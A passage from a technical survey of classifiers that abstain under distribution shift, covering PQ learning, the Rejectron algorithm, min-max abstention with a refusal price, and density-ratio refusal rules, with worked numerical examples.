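Their strategy starts with an empirical risk minimiser. It keeps every rule whose training error is within a margin of 2σ of the minimiser's, and answers where all these rules agree. Here

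σ = 2√((2d ln(2en/d) + ln(8/δ))/n)

With high probability, every rule's training error is within σ of its true error. The rule with the lowest true error then has a training error at most 2σ above the lowest training error of any rule, so the learner keeps it. When all the rules the learner keeps agree on an answer, that answer therefore matches the best rule's.

This match holds for every input, whatever distribution it comes from. But the best rule on P may have a high error on Q, so matching it no longer guarantees a low error after a shift.

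The margin makes the learner refuse many more inputs. For a cut-off on a line with 100,000 evenly spread examples and δ = 5%, the margin is about 7 percentage points of training error. Even if all the labels are clean, the learner keeps every cut-off within about 0.07 of the best one on either side, so it refuses about 14% of inputs, compared with 0.002% without the margin. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 60 points, and if the best cut-off is in the middle, the learner refuses everything. Under favourable noise conditions, the guaranteed refusal rate falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples.

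A strong majority vote among the remaining rules would allow more answers but would not preserve the guarantee. Wiener and El-Yaniv point out that the best rule might differ from all the others on a single rare input. The training data would probably not include that input, and the majority would outvote the best rule there.

To decide whether to answer an input, the learner can find the rule with the lowest training error, then find the lowest training error among rules that give that input the opposite label. The difference between the two errors is the input's "disbelief index", and the learner refuses if the index is at most 2σ. Computing it exactly is intractable in general for noisy linear classification, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate it with support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide gap on both sides. They add the test input with the opposite label and ten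 times the weight of all the training examples combined, retrain, and measure how much the fit worsens. To reduce noise, they take the median over 11 resampled training sets.

They compared this index with distance from the boundary on six medical datasets, training on 100 examples at a time and averaging over 500 random splits. With linear classifiers, the index gave lower error at the same coverage on five datasets and made no clear difference on the sixth, the hepatitis data. On the Pima diabetes data, refusing by distance never brought the error below 8%, while refusing by the index brought it steadily down to zero as refusals increased. With a curved boundary, the index did better on all six datasets.

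These experiments are good evidence for the ranking but not for the guarantee, because with 100 examples the theoretical margin would have made the learner refuse everything. They also don't test distribution shifts, and the method took much longer to run.

### How a false assumption shows itself

The never-wrong guarantee requires that some rule in the class be right about every input. An empty version space is the clearest sign that no such rule exists. Both separability tests in the procedure for linear classifiers then fail, because no linear boundary fits even the original training data.

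Before that happens, a bad label can make the classifier look better. Suppose the learner in the fever example also sees a healthy patient who reads 38.1 after a hot drink. It keeps only thresholds above 38.1 and up to 38.2, so it refuses far fewer readings. But it also labels a feverish patient who reads 37.9 as healthy, with apparent certainty. So a rise in coverage is not evidence that the assumption holds.

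Small samples often fail to show that the assumption is false. If the best rule is wrong on one input in 1,000, it has a 61% chance of fitting all the examples in a training set of 500. A better check is to run the classifier on labelled cases it has not seen. If the assumption is true, the classifier will make no errors, so one wrong answer refutes the assumption, unless the reference label is mistaken. If the classifier answers k cases and gets them all right, its selective risk on P is at most about 3/k, with 95% confidence.

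Some modern versions lack the first warning sign. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies the agreement rule to the final layer of a neural network. The class contains every final layer that fits the labelled images and whose relative scores for the labels change no faster than set limits allow as the network's representation of the image changes. The researcher derives these limits from the final layer they have just trained, so that layer always belongs to the class and the version space is never empty.

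With labels for 50 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the method answered up to 80% of the images when an algorithm chose which to label and 51% when the choice was random. The rest of the network had already learned from the separate training images. On photographs of house numbers, coverage with the same algorithm fell from 78% to 61% as the labelled share rose from 0.5% to 5%. Coverage can fall because each new set of labels changes the trained layer, which changes the class of rules. If the class were fixed, more labels could only eliminate rules and so could never reduce coverage. Khosravani reports low selective risk in several settings, but states that the method certifies agreement among the rules and that correctness requires further assumptions.

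No check on P can show that the class contains a rule that is right on both P and Q. A linear boundary may classify every adult in the training data correctly and still be wrong for children. If no rule in the class is right for both adults and children, the consistent rules can all give a child the same wrong label.

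## Using a batch of unlabelled test inputs to decide what to refuse

The never-wrong learner must refuse an input whenever two rules that fit the training data disagree about it, even if such inputs are rare in use. For intervals or straight lines, this can mean refusing nearly everything. A learner that first sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs needs to refuse only in the regions where such rules disagree and many of the test inputs fall, provided the designer can accept a small share of wrong answers elsewhere.

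Goldwasser and colleagues call this PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. As before, its false refusals on P and joint error on Q must add up to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A PQ learner must be able to reach any ε and δ with data and computing time that grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

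### Why the limit on refusals applies to P

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) acknowledges that this requirement may seem counter-intuitive, since a designer may care only about Q. But if Q has nothing in common with P, the learner can avoid errors only by refusing. A limit on refusals under P still stops the learner from refusing everything, and it also limits refusals under Q to the extent that the two distributions overlap.

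The refusal rate on Q is at most the false refusal rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the bound used earlier for the clinic. To see why, imagine drawing a test input in two steps. First draw an input from P. Then replace it, with overall probability equal to the distance, so that the result follows Q. The classifier can refuse the final input only if it would have refused the original or if the second step replaced it, so the refusal rate is at most the sum of those two probabilities.

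This bound can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judges from photographs whether a mushroom is edible. Its training photographs show 100 equally common species. The test photographs show nine of those species and one new one, again equally common. If the classifier makes no false refusals, it answers on all nine familiar species, so it refuses at most 10% of the test photographs. But the distance is 0.91, so the bound guarantees only that it refuses at most 91%.

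A second bound covers cases like this. Refusals of inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P make up at most Λ times the false refusal rate, as a share of all test inputs. Each familiar mushroom is ten times as common in use as in training. If the false refusal rate is 1%, the refused photographs of familiar species make up at most 10% of test photographs, and those of the new species make up at most another 10%.

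### What the batch adds

Under the earlier rule, which labels everything inside some unknown interval positive, the learner doesn't need the batch if the training data include positive examples. The labels are uncertain only in the two gaps between the positive examples and the nearest negative examples on either side. Refusing to classify points in either gap guarantees no errors and gives a false refusal rate of around 4/n.

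If all the training examples are negative, the learner needs the batch. With it, the learner can refuse only the gaps that contain more than k test inputs and still make at most k errors, as described earlier.

With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, at most 1% of the test inputs get a wrong answer. Fewer than 100 of the 10,001 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs each, so the refused gaps would typically contain about 1% of P. If an adversary filled the widest gaps, the refused gaps would contain about 6% of P on average. A smaller k would mean fewer errors but more refusals. Goldwasser and colleagues write that nobody had previously proved a guarantee for arbitrary P and Q, even for intervals.

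Some classes need no batch if P has a convenient shape. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) discusses linear classifiers when P is a standard Gaussian. If the true boundary passes through the Gaussian's centre, the learner can estimate its direction quite precisely from labelled examples. It can then refuse the inputs that two boundaries close to its estimate would label differently, which make up only a small part of P. But if the boundary may be far from the centre, all the training examples may have the same label, and the learner can learn almost nothing about the direction from them. The method then uses the batch to find and refuse regions where test inputs are much more common than under P.

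### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' main algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class for which the designer has an empirical risk minimiser:

1. Run the minimiser on the labelled examples to get a classifier h.
2. Find a rival, meaning a rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the test inputs not yet refused.
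3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which the two disagree and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop. From then on, answer with h wherever h and all the rivals that caused refusals agree, and refuse everything else.

Each time the algorithm returns to step 2, it has just refused more than a fraction ε of the batch, so it returns at most 1/ε times.

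Suppose the classifiers are cut-offs on a line, the highest negative training example is at 0.48, the lowest positive one is at 0.52, and h cuts at 0.50. Of 1,000 test inputs, 300 are at 0.49, four are between 0.50 and 0.52, and the rest are outside the gap. With ε at 1%, the first rival might cut at 0.485. It labels 30% of the batch differently from h, so the algorithm refuses everything from 0.485 up to 0.50. The next rival can differ from h on at most four of the remaining inputs, or 0.4% of the batch, so the algorithm stops. It still answers between 0.50 and 0.52, where the never-wrong learner would refuse.

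Finding a rival looks harder than ordinary training, because the learner wants agreement on one set of inputs and disagreement on another. Rejectron does it with a single call to the minimiser, using an artificial dataset. This contains n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each test input not yet refused, with the opposite of h's label. A rule's number of errors on this dataset is then

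(n + 1) × (training examples on which it disagrees with h) + (remaining test inputs on which it agrees with h)

Disagreeing with h on even one training example adds n + 1 errors, more than a rule could avoid by disagreeing with h on all n test inputs. The rule with the fewest errors therefore agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many test inputs as that allows.

With 100,000 training examples, the artificial dataset has about ten billion rows. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) avoids the copies by giving each of the m test inputs a weight of 1/(m + 1). A harder problem arises when no rule in the class fits the reversed labels perfectly, because minimising errors on such data can be infeasible even for linear classifiers.

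If ε is less than 1/n, Rejectron refuses exactly the test inputs in the disagreement region, as the never-wrong learner would. This is because a rival that disagrees with h on a single test input is enough to cause a refusal. A larger ε lets Rejectron ignore rivals that disagree with h on only a few test inputs.

### Why it works

The stopping rule limits the errors. When the algorithm stops, the answered inputs on which any one possible rival disagrees with h make up at most a share ε of the whole batch. The true rule f is a possible rival, because it belongs to the class and fits the training data. The joint error on the batch is therefore at most ε, whatever the batch contains.

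Rejectron never refuses a training input, because h and all the rivals agree there. To limit false refusals, we need to show that it also refuses few fresh inputs from P. Suppose we pool the n training inputs with n fresh ones and split the pool randomly in half. If a refusal rule would refuse s inputs in the pool, the chance that all s land in the fresh half is at most 1 in 2^s. A given rule is therefore very unlikely to refuse many fresh inputs and no training inputs.

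The learner chooses its refusal rule after seeing the data, so the argument has to cover every rule it could have chosen. A refusal rule is determined by h and at most 1/ε rivals. A class with VC dimension d can label the 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways, which limits the number of possible combinations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the refused share of fresh inputs is then at most

(1/n) × ((2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))

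The never-wrong learner's refusals may depend on disagreements among any number of rules that fit the training data, so it may have to refuse every input, even for a class as simple as intervals.

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Limit on joint error in the batch (ε) | Most rounds | Limit on false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 35% |
| 2% | 50 | 18% |
| 5.9% | 16 | 5.9% |
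| 20% | 5 | 1.8% |

Halving the error limit roughly doubles the limit on false refusals, so the designer has to choose between these pairs of limits. Alternatively, the designer can assign a loss to each refusal and minimise the worst-case loss, an approach Kalai and Kanade study.

### Applying the rule to future inputs

The table covers only the batch the learner has seen. If the designer wants to keep using the same refusal rule on new inputs from Q, the guarantee is weaker, because the rule may fit the batch partly by luck. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false refusal rate on P is at most ε* and the joint error on Q is at most 2ε*, where

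ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

With the same d, n and δ, ε* is 0.099. The classifier may therefore refuse up to about 10% of ordinary inputs and have a joint error of up to about 20% on Q. If it answers half of the inputs from Q, up to about 40% of its answers could be wrong. With only 1,000 examples, the limit on joint error is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering the limits to 1% false refusals and 2% joint error would take about 14 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled test inputs. If test inputs came from P, a standard bound with the original 100,000 examples would limit the error of a classifier that always answers to about 0.4%.

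### Where the square root comes from

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the ordinary bound is of order d/n and the PQ bound is of order √(d/n). A simpler case shows why. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.01% of P, and the designer knows exactly how common each input is under P and Q. The designer could refuse every input that is more than 100 times as common under Q as under P. Such inputs make up less than 1% of P. Errors on the remaining inputs are at most 100 times as common under Q as under P, so the joint error is at most 1%. An error rate of ε² on P thus becomes a limit of ε on both false refusals and joint error.

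The designer usually can't estimate these ratios. If every image is different, samples from two identical sources can look just like samples from two sources with nothing in common. Rejectron achieves the same square-root rate without estimating the ratios.

No method can improve on that rate for every class. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof uses a class of rules that each label exactly d inputs positive. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, P is spread evenly over 800,000 inputs, and Q evenly over 2,828 of them, including all ten positive ones. The training data contain about 12% of those 2,828 inputs. If the learner refuses the other 2,500 or so, it refuses about 0.3% of P. If it labels them all negative, it misses about nine positive inputs, which make up about 0.3% of Q. Labelling them all positive would be far worse. Unlabelled test inputs don't help, because they look the same whichever ten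 inputs are positive.

In this example, the best possible total of false refusals and joint error is about 0.3%, while Rejectron's guarantee allows about 30%. The guarantee matches the best possible rate up to constants and logarithms, which account for this factor of 100. Rejectron may do much better in practice than its guarantee, but we can't determine how much better from the theory.

### An adversary who has seen the classifier

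The limits in the table also hold against the white-box adversary described earlier, who inspects h and the learner's code before replacing any number of real test inputs. In this version, a false refusal is a refusal on an input that the adversary left alone. In the balanced row, false refusals and wrong answers each make up at most 5.9% of the batch. If the adversary replaces 20% of the inputs, the system refuses at most about 26% of the batch.

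The adversary gains nothing by repeating an error thousands of times, because the copies make it easier for a rival to exceed the limit ε. It can still get wrong answers through if they make up at most ε of the batch. Adding correctly labelled training examples doesn't help it either, since the true rule still fits them all, and the learner only has to increase the number of copies in the artificial dataset accordingly. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who adds falsely labelled examples.

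### Choosing refusals without labels

A second algorithm, URejectron, uses unlabelled training and test inputs to decide what to refuse. It searches for two rules in the class that agree on every training input but disagree on many test inputs, whereas Rejectron compares h with a rival. URejectron refuses the test inputs on which the two rules disagree, then repeats the search. Its limits on the batch are the same as Rejectron's, and they hold simultaneously for every possible true rule in the class. A designer can therefore combine URejectron with a classifier trained separately, including one with more than two labels.

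The drawback of URejectron is that it may refuse inputs whose labels are obvious from the training data. In the cut-off example, suppose two neighbouring training inputs at 0.20 and 0.30 are both negative, and many test inputs are at 0.25. Rejectron answers "negative", because every cut-off that fits the labels is above 0.48. URejectron ignores the labels, so it can compare cut-offs of 0.22 and 0.28, and it refuses because these agree on all the training inputs but disagree at 0.25.

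URejectron also needs a more powerful minimiser, because it has to search over regions where two rules disagree. For cut-offs, these regions are intervals, which are easy to search, but the search can be much harder for richer classes.

### When no rule is perfect

The results so far assume that some rule in the class is right about every input. Without that assumption, large errors may remain even with unlimited data. For example, suppose ten rare kinds of input each make up 1% of P, and all the training labels are negative. The best rule in the class labels exactly one of the ten kinds positive, so it is wrong on 1% of P, but it turns out to be right on all of Q, which is spread evenly over the ten kinds.

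The learner cannot tell from the data which kind is positive. If it refuses all ten, it refuses 10% of P. If it labels them all negative, it is wrong on 10% of Q. If it refuses some and labels the rest negative, its refusal rate on P and its error rate on Q still add up to 10% on average. The best rule has an error rate of only 1%. In general, the total is of the order of the square root of the best rule's error rate.

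Rejectron can get within a constant factor of this floor if the designer knows a limit η on the best rule's error under both distributions. The algorithm then allows a rival to disagree with h on some training examples and gives those disagreements a much lower weight, which depends on η. But the guarantee is weak, allowing about 57% false refusals and 30% joint error when η is 1% and data is unlimited. The later bound from Chandrasekaran and colleagues would allow about 14% and 15% in the same case, although their method requires a suitable class and a well-behaved training distribution.

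Random mistakes in the training labels are easier to handle in principle. If each label has less than a 50% chance of being wrong, and some rule in the class gives the correct labels, the learner can use a second labelled sample to clean the first and then run Rejectron. The second sample must be large enough for all n cleaned labels to be right with high probability. Its size grows with n², so with n = 100,000, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it would need tens of trillions of examples, ignoring constants.

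### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) and built two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each test set was new lower-case letters from the same source as the training images.

The other half of the first set was designed to imitate a spammer's behaviour. For each letter, the researchers found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. The other half of the second set contained the same eight letters as capitals, which the classifier had never seen.

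The researchers used a very simple form of URejectron with only one round. They trained a model to distinguish training images from test images, instead of searching for two rules that disagree, and refused the images it confidently identified as test images. They tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a small neural network. Without refusals, the random forest had an error rate of 3.6% on ordinary letters and the neural network 1.3%. On both test sets, some thresholds gave few refusals on ordinary letters and few errors among the answered test images.

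The comparison method was SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to refuse from the training data alone. It did very well on the set with capitals, refusing 46% of the images, mostly capitals, and getting 0.8% of its answers wrong. On the spam set, half of which was ordinary letters, it refused only 24% of the images and so answered most of the spam. The paper reports an error rate of 77% there, but that can't be the rate over all the answered images. SelectiveNet almost never got the ordinary letters wrong, so at most about 66% of its answers could have been wrong.

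The experiment supports the claim that a batch can expose repeated errors that look normal one at a time. But thousands of nearly identical images are easy to spot, and a cleverer attacker would vary them. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Goldwasser and colleagues' method performed poorly in a practical deep-learning setting under strong attacks designed for defences that use the test batch. It also reports that a different method combining refusal with access to the batch could improve robustness.

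Ginsberg and colleagues point out that Rejectron also has no way to control overfitting, which is a problem with large neural networks. A flexible enough network can fit every training label and still reverse h's label on almost any test input, even an ordinary one, so Rejectron could refuse nearly everything. They therefore also train rival classifiers to disagree with h on a fresh sample from P, and count only the extra disagreement on the test batch as evidence of a shift.

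### Small batches, changed labels and unequal refusals

A batch may contain too few examples of a new pattern for Rejectron to refuse them. Suppose a clinic checks 50 scans at a time, and two of them show a new disease. With ε at 5%, Rejectron can misclassify both, because a classifier that disagrees with h only on those two scans disagrees on 4% of the batch, which is below ε. With ε below 2%, Rejectron would refuse both if any consistent rule labelled them differently from h, but it would also refuse every other scan on which consistent rules disagree, as the never-wrong learner does.

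More training data can't fully make up for a small batch. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, against a white-box adversary, the total of false refusals and joint error must be at least of order √(d/m) for some classes when the batch size m is smaller than n. The clinic could pool several weeks of scans, but then some patients would wait weeks for an answer. It could also use the batch only to detect whether something has changed. Ginsberg and colleagues' test for harmful shifts can work with as few as ten test inputs, but it flags the whole batch and doesn't identify which inputs to refuse.

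The method also fails if labels change meaning. If new medical guidelines reclassify a common finding as abnormal, scans with that finding may look exactly like training scans labelled "normal". Every rival has to agree with h on those training scans, so Rejectron answers with the old label. Only new labels can reveal the change, because the unlabelled batch contains no sign of it.

Finally, refusals may fall mainly on people who are rare in the training data. The guarantee of 10% false refusals would allow a system to refuse every member of a group that makes up 10% of P. A group missing from P has no protection against refusal. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial systems that classify gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because most of the training images showed light-skinned ones. They advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend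 collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

A designer can measure each group's refusal rate without labels, and can also limit each group's errors if unlabelled inputs from that group are available. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a learner can mix k test distributions with P in equal parts and aim for a total of ε/(k + 1) on the mixture. The joint errors on P and all k distributions, plus the false refusal rate on P, then add up to at most ε. With four groups, the target is five times stricter, which takes roughly 25 times as much data. The system could still meet its error limits by refusing most of the inputs from one group, so the designer would also have to check each group's refusal rate.

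## Minimising the worst-case loss when each refusal has a price

Rejectron requires the designer to pick a limit on errors. A hospital may find it easier to estimate that a second reading is about a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis. Kalai and Kanade's "min-max abstention" uses such an estimate directly, as the loss c for each refusal, and chooses refusals to minimise the largest possible loss on the test batch.

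### A problem with no unknowns

The learner first fits a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples. It then receives n unlabelled test inputs and chooses a refusal probability aᵢ for each. If the true rule were g, the expected loss on input i would be

c × aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × (1 if g and h disagree on input i, otherwise 0)

The true rule is unknown but lies in the version space. For any choice of refusal probabilities, the learner can therefore find the rule in the version space that would give the highest average loss. It picks the probabilities that minimise this highest loss.

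Kalai and Kanade stress that this problem has "no unknowns". The learner has the test inputs, h, c and the training labels, which determine the version space. It does not need to estimate the distributions P and Q, because they do not appear in the problem.

One rule determines the correct labels for the whole batch, so the worst-case loss over the batch can be smaller than the sum of the worst-case losses on each input. Suppose c = 0.3, there are 20 test inputs, and the version space contains h and five other rules. One of these disagrees with h on six inputs. The other four each disagree with h on one input, a different one for each rule and none among the six. The rules disagree on ten inputs in total, but h can be wrong on at most six. The table gives total losses over the batch.

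| Inputs refused | Loss if h is right | Loss if the six-input rival is right | Loss if one of the other four is right | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All ten contested inputs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The six | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Five of the six | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A learner that judged each input separately would refuse all ten. Rejectron with a 10% error limit would refuse the six and then stop, because each remaining rival disagrees with h on only 5% of the batch. Min-max abstention refuses only five of the six. Answering the sixth doesn't raise the worst-case loss, because the learner already risks one error if any of the other four rivals is true, and only one rule can be true. Refusing each of the six with probability 5/6 works equally well, since the expected number of refusals is still five.

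The best choice also depends on the price c of each refusal. Refusing five inputs gives a loss of at most 5c + 1, and refusing all ten gives a loss of 10c, so the learner should refuse all ten if c is below 0.2.

### Searching for the worst rule

For a rich class, the learner can't list every rule in the version space. It can still find the refusal probabilities by repeating two steps:

1. Find the consistent rule with the highest loss under the current probabilities.
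2. Raise the refusal probabilities where that rule disagrees with h, and lower them elsewhere.

For the first step, the learner can train on reversed test labels, as Rejectron does, but give less weight to inputs it will probably refuse. For the second, Kalai and Kanade use the ellipsoid algorithm, a standard optimisation method that repeatedly shrinks the region in which the solution can lie. They note that simpler methods would also work. The resulting worst-case loss is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

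### What the bound guarantees

As mentioned earlier, the expected loss is at most

c × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

To see why, suppose someone made the test batch by drawing n inputs from P and replacing some of them. A learner who knew which inputs had been replaced could refuse exactly those, at a loss of c each. On the rest, it would have only the ordinary error of a classifier that fits n examples, which the second term covers. The min-max learner doesn't know which inputs were replaced, but refusing exactly those is one of its options, so the option it chooses has a worst-case loss no higher than that, apart from the small error in the search.

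With d = 10, n = 100,000, a distance of 0.1 and c = 0.2, the bound is 0.02 + 0.0036, or about 0.024. The bound applies to the combined loss from refusals and errors, so the system might refuse about 12% of inputs and make no errors, or refuse none and get 2.4% wrong. Rejectron's limits for future inputs, with the same d and n, were about 10% false refusals and 20% joint error. With c = 0.2, those limits guarantee only a loss of at most about 0.24, ten times as high.

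The min-max bound also holds for future inputs from Q. To get a refusal probability for a new input, the learner replaces one input in the batch with it and solves the problem again.

The distance can exaggerate the difficulty when Q merely concentrates on part of P. Kalai and Kanade therefore prove a tighter bound. For any k of at least 1, the expected loss is at most

c × (excess of Q over k times P) + 2dk log₂(3n)/n

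where the excess adds up Q(x) − kP(x) over all inputs for which this is positive. In the earlier mushroom example, the distance of 0.91 makes the first bound about 0.19 with the same d, n and price. With k = 10, only the new species, which makes up 10% of test photographs, counts as excess, and the bound falls to 0.02 + 0.036, or about 0.056.

Kalai and Kanade also consider choosing h and the refusals together, which halves the logarithmic term but doesn't improve its order. A designer therefore loses little by adding refusals to a classifier that already fits the training data.

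### Why the square-root limit does not apply

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their square-root limit for the sum of false refusals on P and joint error on Q. The min-max bound has a d/n term, up to logarithms, because it penalises refusals on Q and does not separately limit refusals on P.

In the earlier example from their proof, a learner that refuses every input of Q missing from the training data refuses only 0.3% of P but 88% of Q. At c = 0.2, the loss from these refusals is about 0.18. Labelling the same inputs negative gives a loss of about 0.003, so a learner given c would label them rather than refuse.

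The loss of 0.003 is still of order √(d/n), so putting a price on refusals hasn't removed the difficulty. But the distance between P and Q here is 0.996, and the min-max bound on the loss is about 0.2. When P and Q are the same, the distance term vanishes and only the d/n term remains, whereas Rejectron's guarantee keeps its square-root term.

### Why the bound is only an average

The bound is on the expected loss because the number of unfamiliar inputs varies between batches. Kalai and Kanade illustrate this with two types of input. All the training inputs are of the first type, but half of Q is of the second, and the training data contain no information about the second type's label. If c is below one half, the learner can't do better than refuse every input of the second type.

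A batch of 10,000 contains 5,000 of these on average, with a standard deviation of 50. About one batch in six contains at least 5,050, and refusing them all costs at least 0.005c more than the distance term. This excess shrinks only as 1/√n, so a bound with only the distance term and a d/n term cannot hold with high probability.

At realistic sizes the excess hardly matters. With 100,000 test inputs, a distance of 0.1 and c = 0.2, one standard deviation adds about 0.0002 to the distance term. The problem disappears entirely if the bound counts the inputs an adversary actually replaced. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most

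c × (share of inputs replaced) + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n

If the adversary replaces 10% of the batch, this is again about 0.024 at δ = 0.05. It holds even if the adversary has seen h and the learner's code.

### Choosing between a price and limits

A guarantee on the priced loss can be converted into separate limits on errors on Q and false refusals on P. Kalai and Kanade build an artificial test batch from fresh inputs from P and a small share λ from Q, and set the price of a refusal close to λ so that the two rates count about equally. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and their choice of λ = 1%, the rates add up to at most about 70%. Raising λ to about 8% lowers this to about 17%, compared with 30% for Rejectron, although the 17% is only an average. They also show that converting Rejectron's limits into a bound on the priced loss leaves a square-root term, so they regard the price formulation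 as stronger.

But a price on refusal doesn't guarantee any coverage. An operator who has promised to answer 70% of requests needs a separate coverage guarantee, like the one Liu and colleagues studied. They show that the lower bounds on the data needed to certify both coverage and risk fall to zero as the required coverage does.

The simple loss also treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas Kalan and colleagues limit the two errors separately. Some harms from refusal are hard to quantify. Kalai and Kanade mention that showing refused cases to a human could reveal whose data they are.

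*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) argues that the cost of a refusal is often easier to specify than a refusal rate. That seems right for a company that pays for each human review, but less so for a hospital with a fixed number of radiologists.

The price of refusing can also be derived from a worst case. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) studies policies that choose between two treatments and can earn a bonus for abstaining, which means choosing at random. Suppose the true outcomes may have shifted from those in the data by up to α on average. In the worst case, committing to a treatment loses α and abstaining loses α/2. Maximising the worst-case value is therefore equivalent to giving a bonus of α/2 for abstaining.

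### Predicting numbers

Kalai and Kanade extend min-max abstention to linear regression, where the system predicts a number. They assume that the average outcome for an input is a linear function of its measurements, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and that average. At a price of c = 0.04, a refusal is therefore as bad as a prediction that is off by 0.2.

The outcomes are noisy, so there may be no linear function that fits them exactly. The learner keeps every linear function whose predictions on the training inputs are close to those of the best fit, then chooses when to refuse so as to minimise the largest loss over these functions.

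Suppose a hospital uses two measurements, and the second was zero for every training patient. The data contain no information about the second measurement's weight. If this weight is known only to lie between −0.8 and 0.8, and the fitted function sets it to zero, the prediction for a patient whose second measurement is z may be off by up to 0.8|z|. With c = 0.04, the learner should answer if |z| is below 0.25 and refuse if it is above. Unlike in the example with 20 inputs, one function can be the worst for every patient at once.

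Reversing labels doesn't work in regression, because a number has no opposite label. For linear functions, the worst one can be found efficiently by maximising a quadratic function under two constraints. Kalai and Kanade don't know of an efficient method for more general regression.

The expected loss is at most c times the distance plus a term of order (log n)/√n. The constants in the proof are large, making the second term about 0.6 for n = 100,000. For comparison, always predicting zero has a loss of at most 1, because outcomes lie between −1 and 1. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 400 million examples. The result shows that the approach works in principle, but a designer couldn't rely on the guarantee in practice.

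In *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function*, El-Yaniv and Wiener had earlier proposed refusing any input where some near-best function differs from the fitted one by at least ε. With high probability, every answer is then within ε of the best function's prediction. To check an input, their method refits the function with its prediction there shifted up or down by ε, and measures how much the training error rises. A small rise means the data can't rule out the other prediction, so the system refuses. For linear regression, a formula gives the result directly.

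They trained on 30 examples at a time and compared their method with refusing inputs far from any training example. At the same coverage, their method had clearly lower error on four of the five datasets they plotted and about the same error on the fifth. The match with the best function holds at every answered input, including inputs from Q, but coverage is guaranteed only for P.

Other methods for regression refuse where outcomes are noisy. Even a perfect prediction of the average has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outcome, so *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023) assigns a fixed loss to each refusal and uses a statistical test on that variance to decide when to refuse. In *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025), Dombry and Zaoui predict the whole distribution of outcomes, fix the refusal rate, and refuse where the predicted outcomes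 are most uncertain. Kalai and Kanade's learner would answer for a patient with a highly variable outcome if the data determined the average well, because its loss for answering counts only errors in the average.

### Refusing by density ratio

If the designer knows P and Q, a simpler rule is to answer input x with probability

min(1, k × P(x)/Q(x))

Kalai and Kanade use this rule to prove their tighter bound. Under it, the classifier always answers inputs that are at most k times as common in use as in training. If k = 2 and an input is 20 times as common in use as in training, the classifier answers it one time in ten.

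The rule doesn't need a hypothesis class. Suppose all we know about a classifier is that its error rate on P is at most η. Any input makes up at most k times as large a share of the answered test inputs, counted out of all test inputs, as it does of P, so the joint error on Q is at most kη. The total loss is at most

c × (excess of Q over k times P) + kη

and the designer chooses k to minimise it.

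In the clinic example, children go from 10% of patients to 40%. Suppose η is 3% and c is 0.2. If all the errors on P are on children, the classifier is wrong about 30% of children, and answering everyone gives a loss of 0.12. Refusing all children gives a loss of 0.08 from refusals alone, and if the errors are all on adults, the total is 0.10. The best choice is k = 2/3, where the classifier answers for every adult and for one child in six, chosen at random. The loss is then at most 0.087, and the joint error is 2% whether the errors fall on children or adults.

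This rule gives the lowest worst-case loss when an adversary can place errors anywhere, as long as the average error rate on P is at most η. It can be too cautious about very rare inputs, because it allows for error rates above 100% on them. It also has some chance of answering any input with nonzero probability under P, however unusual, which a designer may not want if a single wrong answer could be disastrous.

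A wrong forecast weakens the protection. If the clinic expected children to remain at 10%, the rule would answer for everyone, and the loss could reach 0.12. Irrelevant differences between training and test inputs can instead cause too many refusals. If each input includes a timestamp, every test input has a later timestamp than any training input, so P(x) is zero and the rule refuses everything.

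*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) uses a different ratio, between the data distribution and an idealised distribution on which a trained model performs well. The search for this idealised distribution includes a penalty for moving away from the data distribution, and the resulting ratio determines which inputs to refuse. The method doesn't require knowing Q, but this also means the ratio can't show that the inputs have changed.

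| | Min-max abstention | Density-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions | Needs only samples: labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q | Needs P(x) and Q(x) for every input |
| Labelling rule | Must belong to a known hypothesis class | Can be anything, if the classifier's error on P is known to be low |
| Computation | Repeated searches for the worst consistent rule | One ratio per input |

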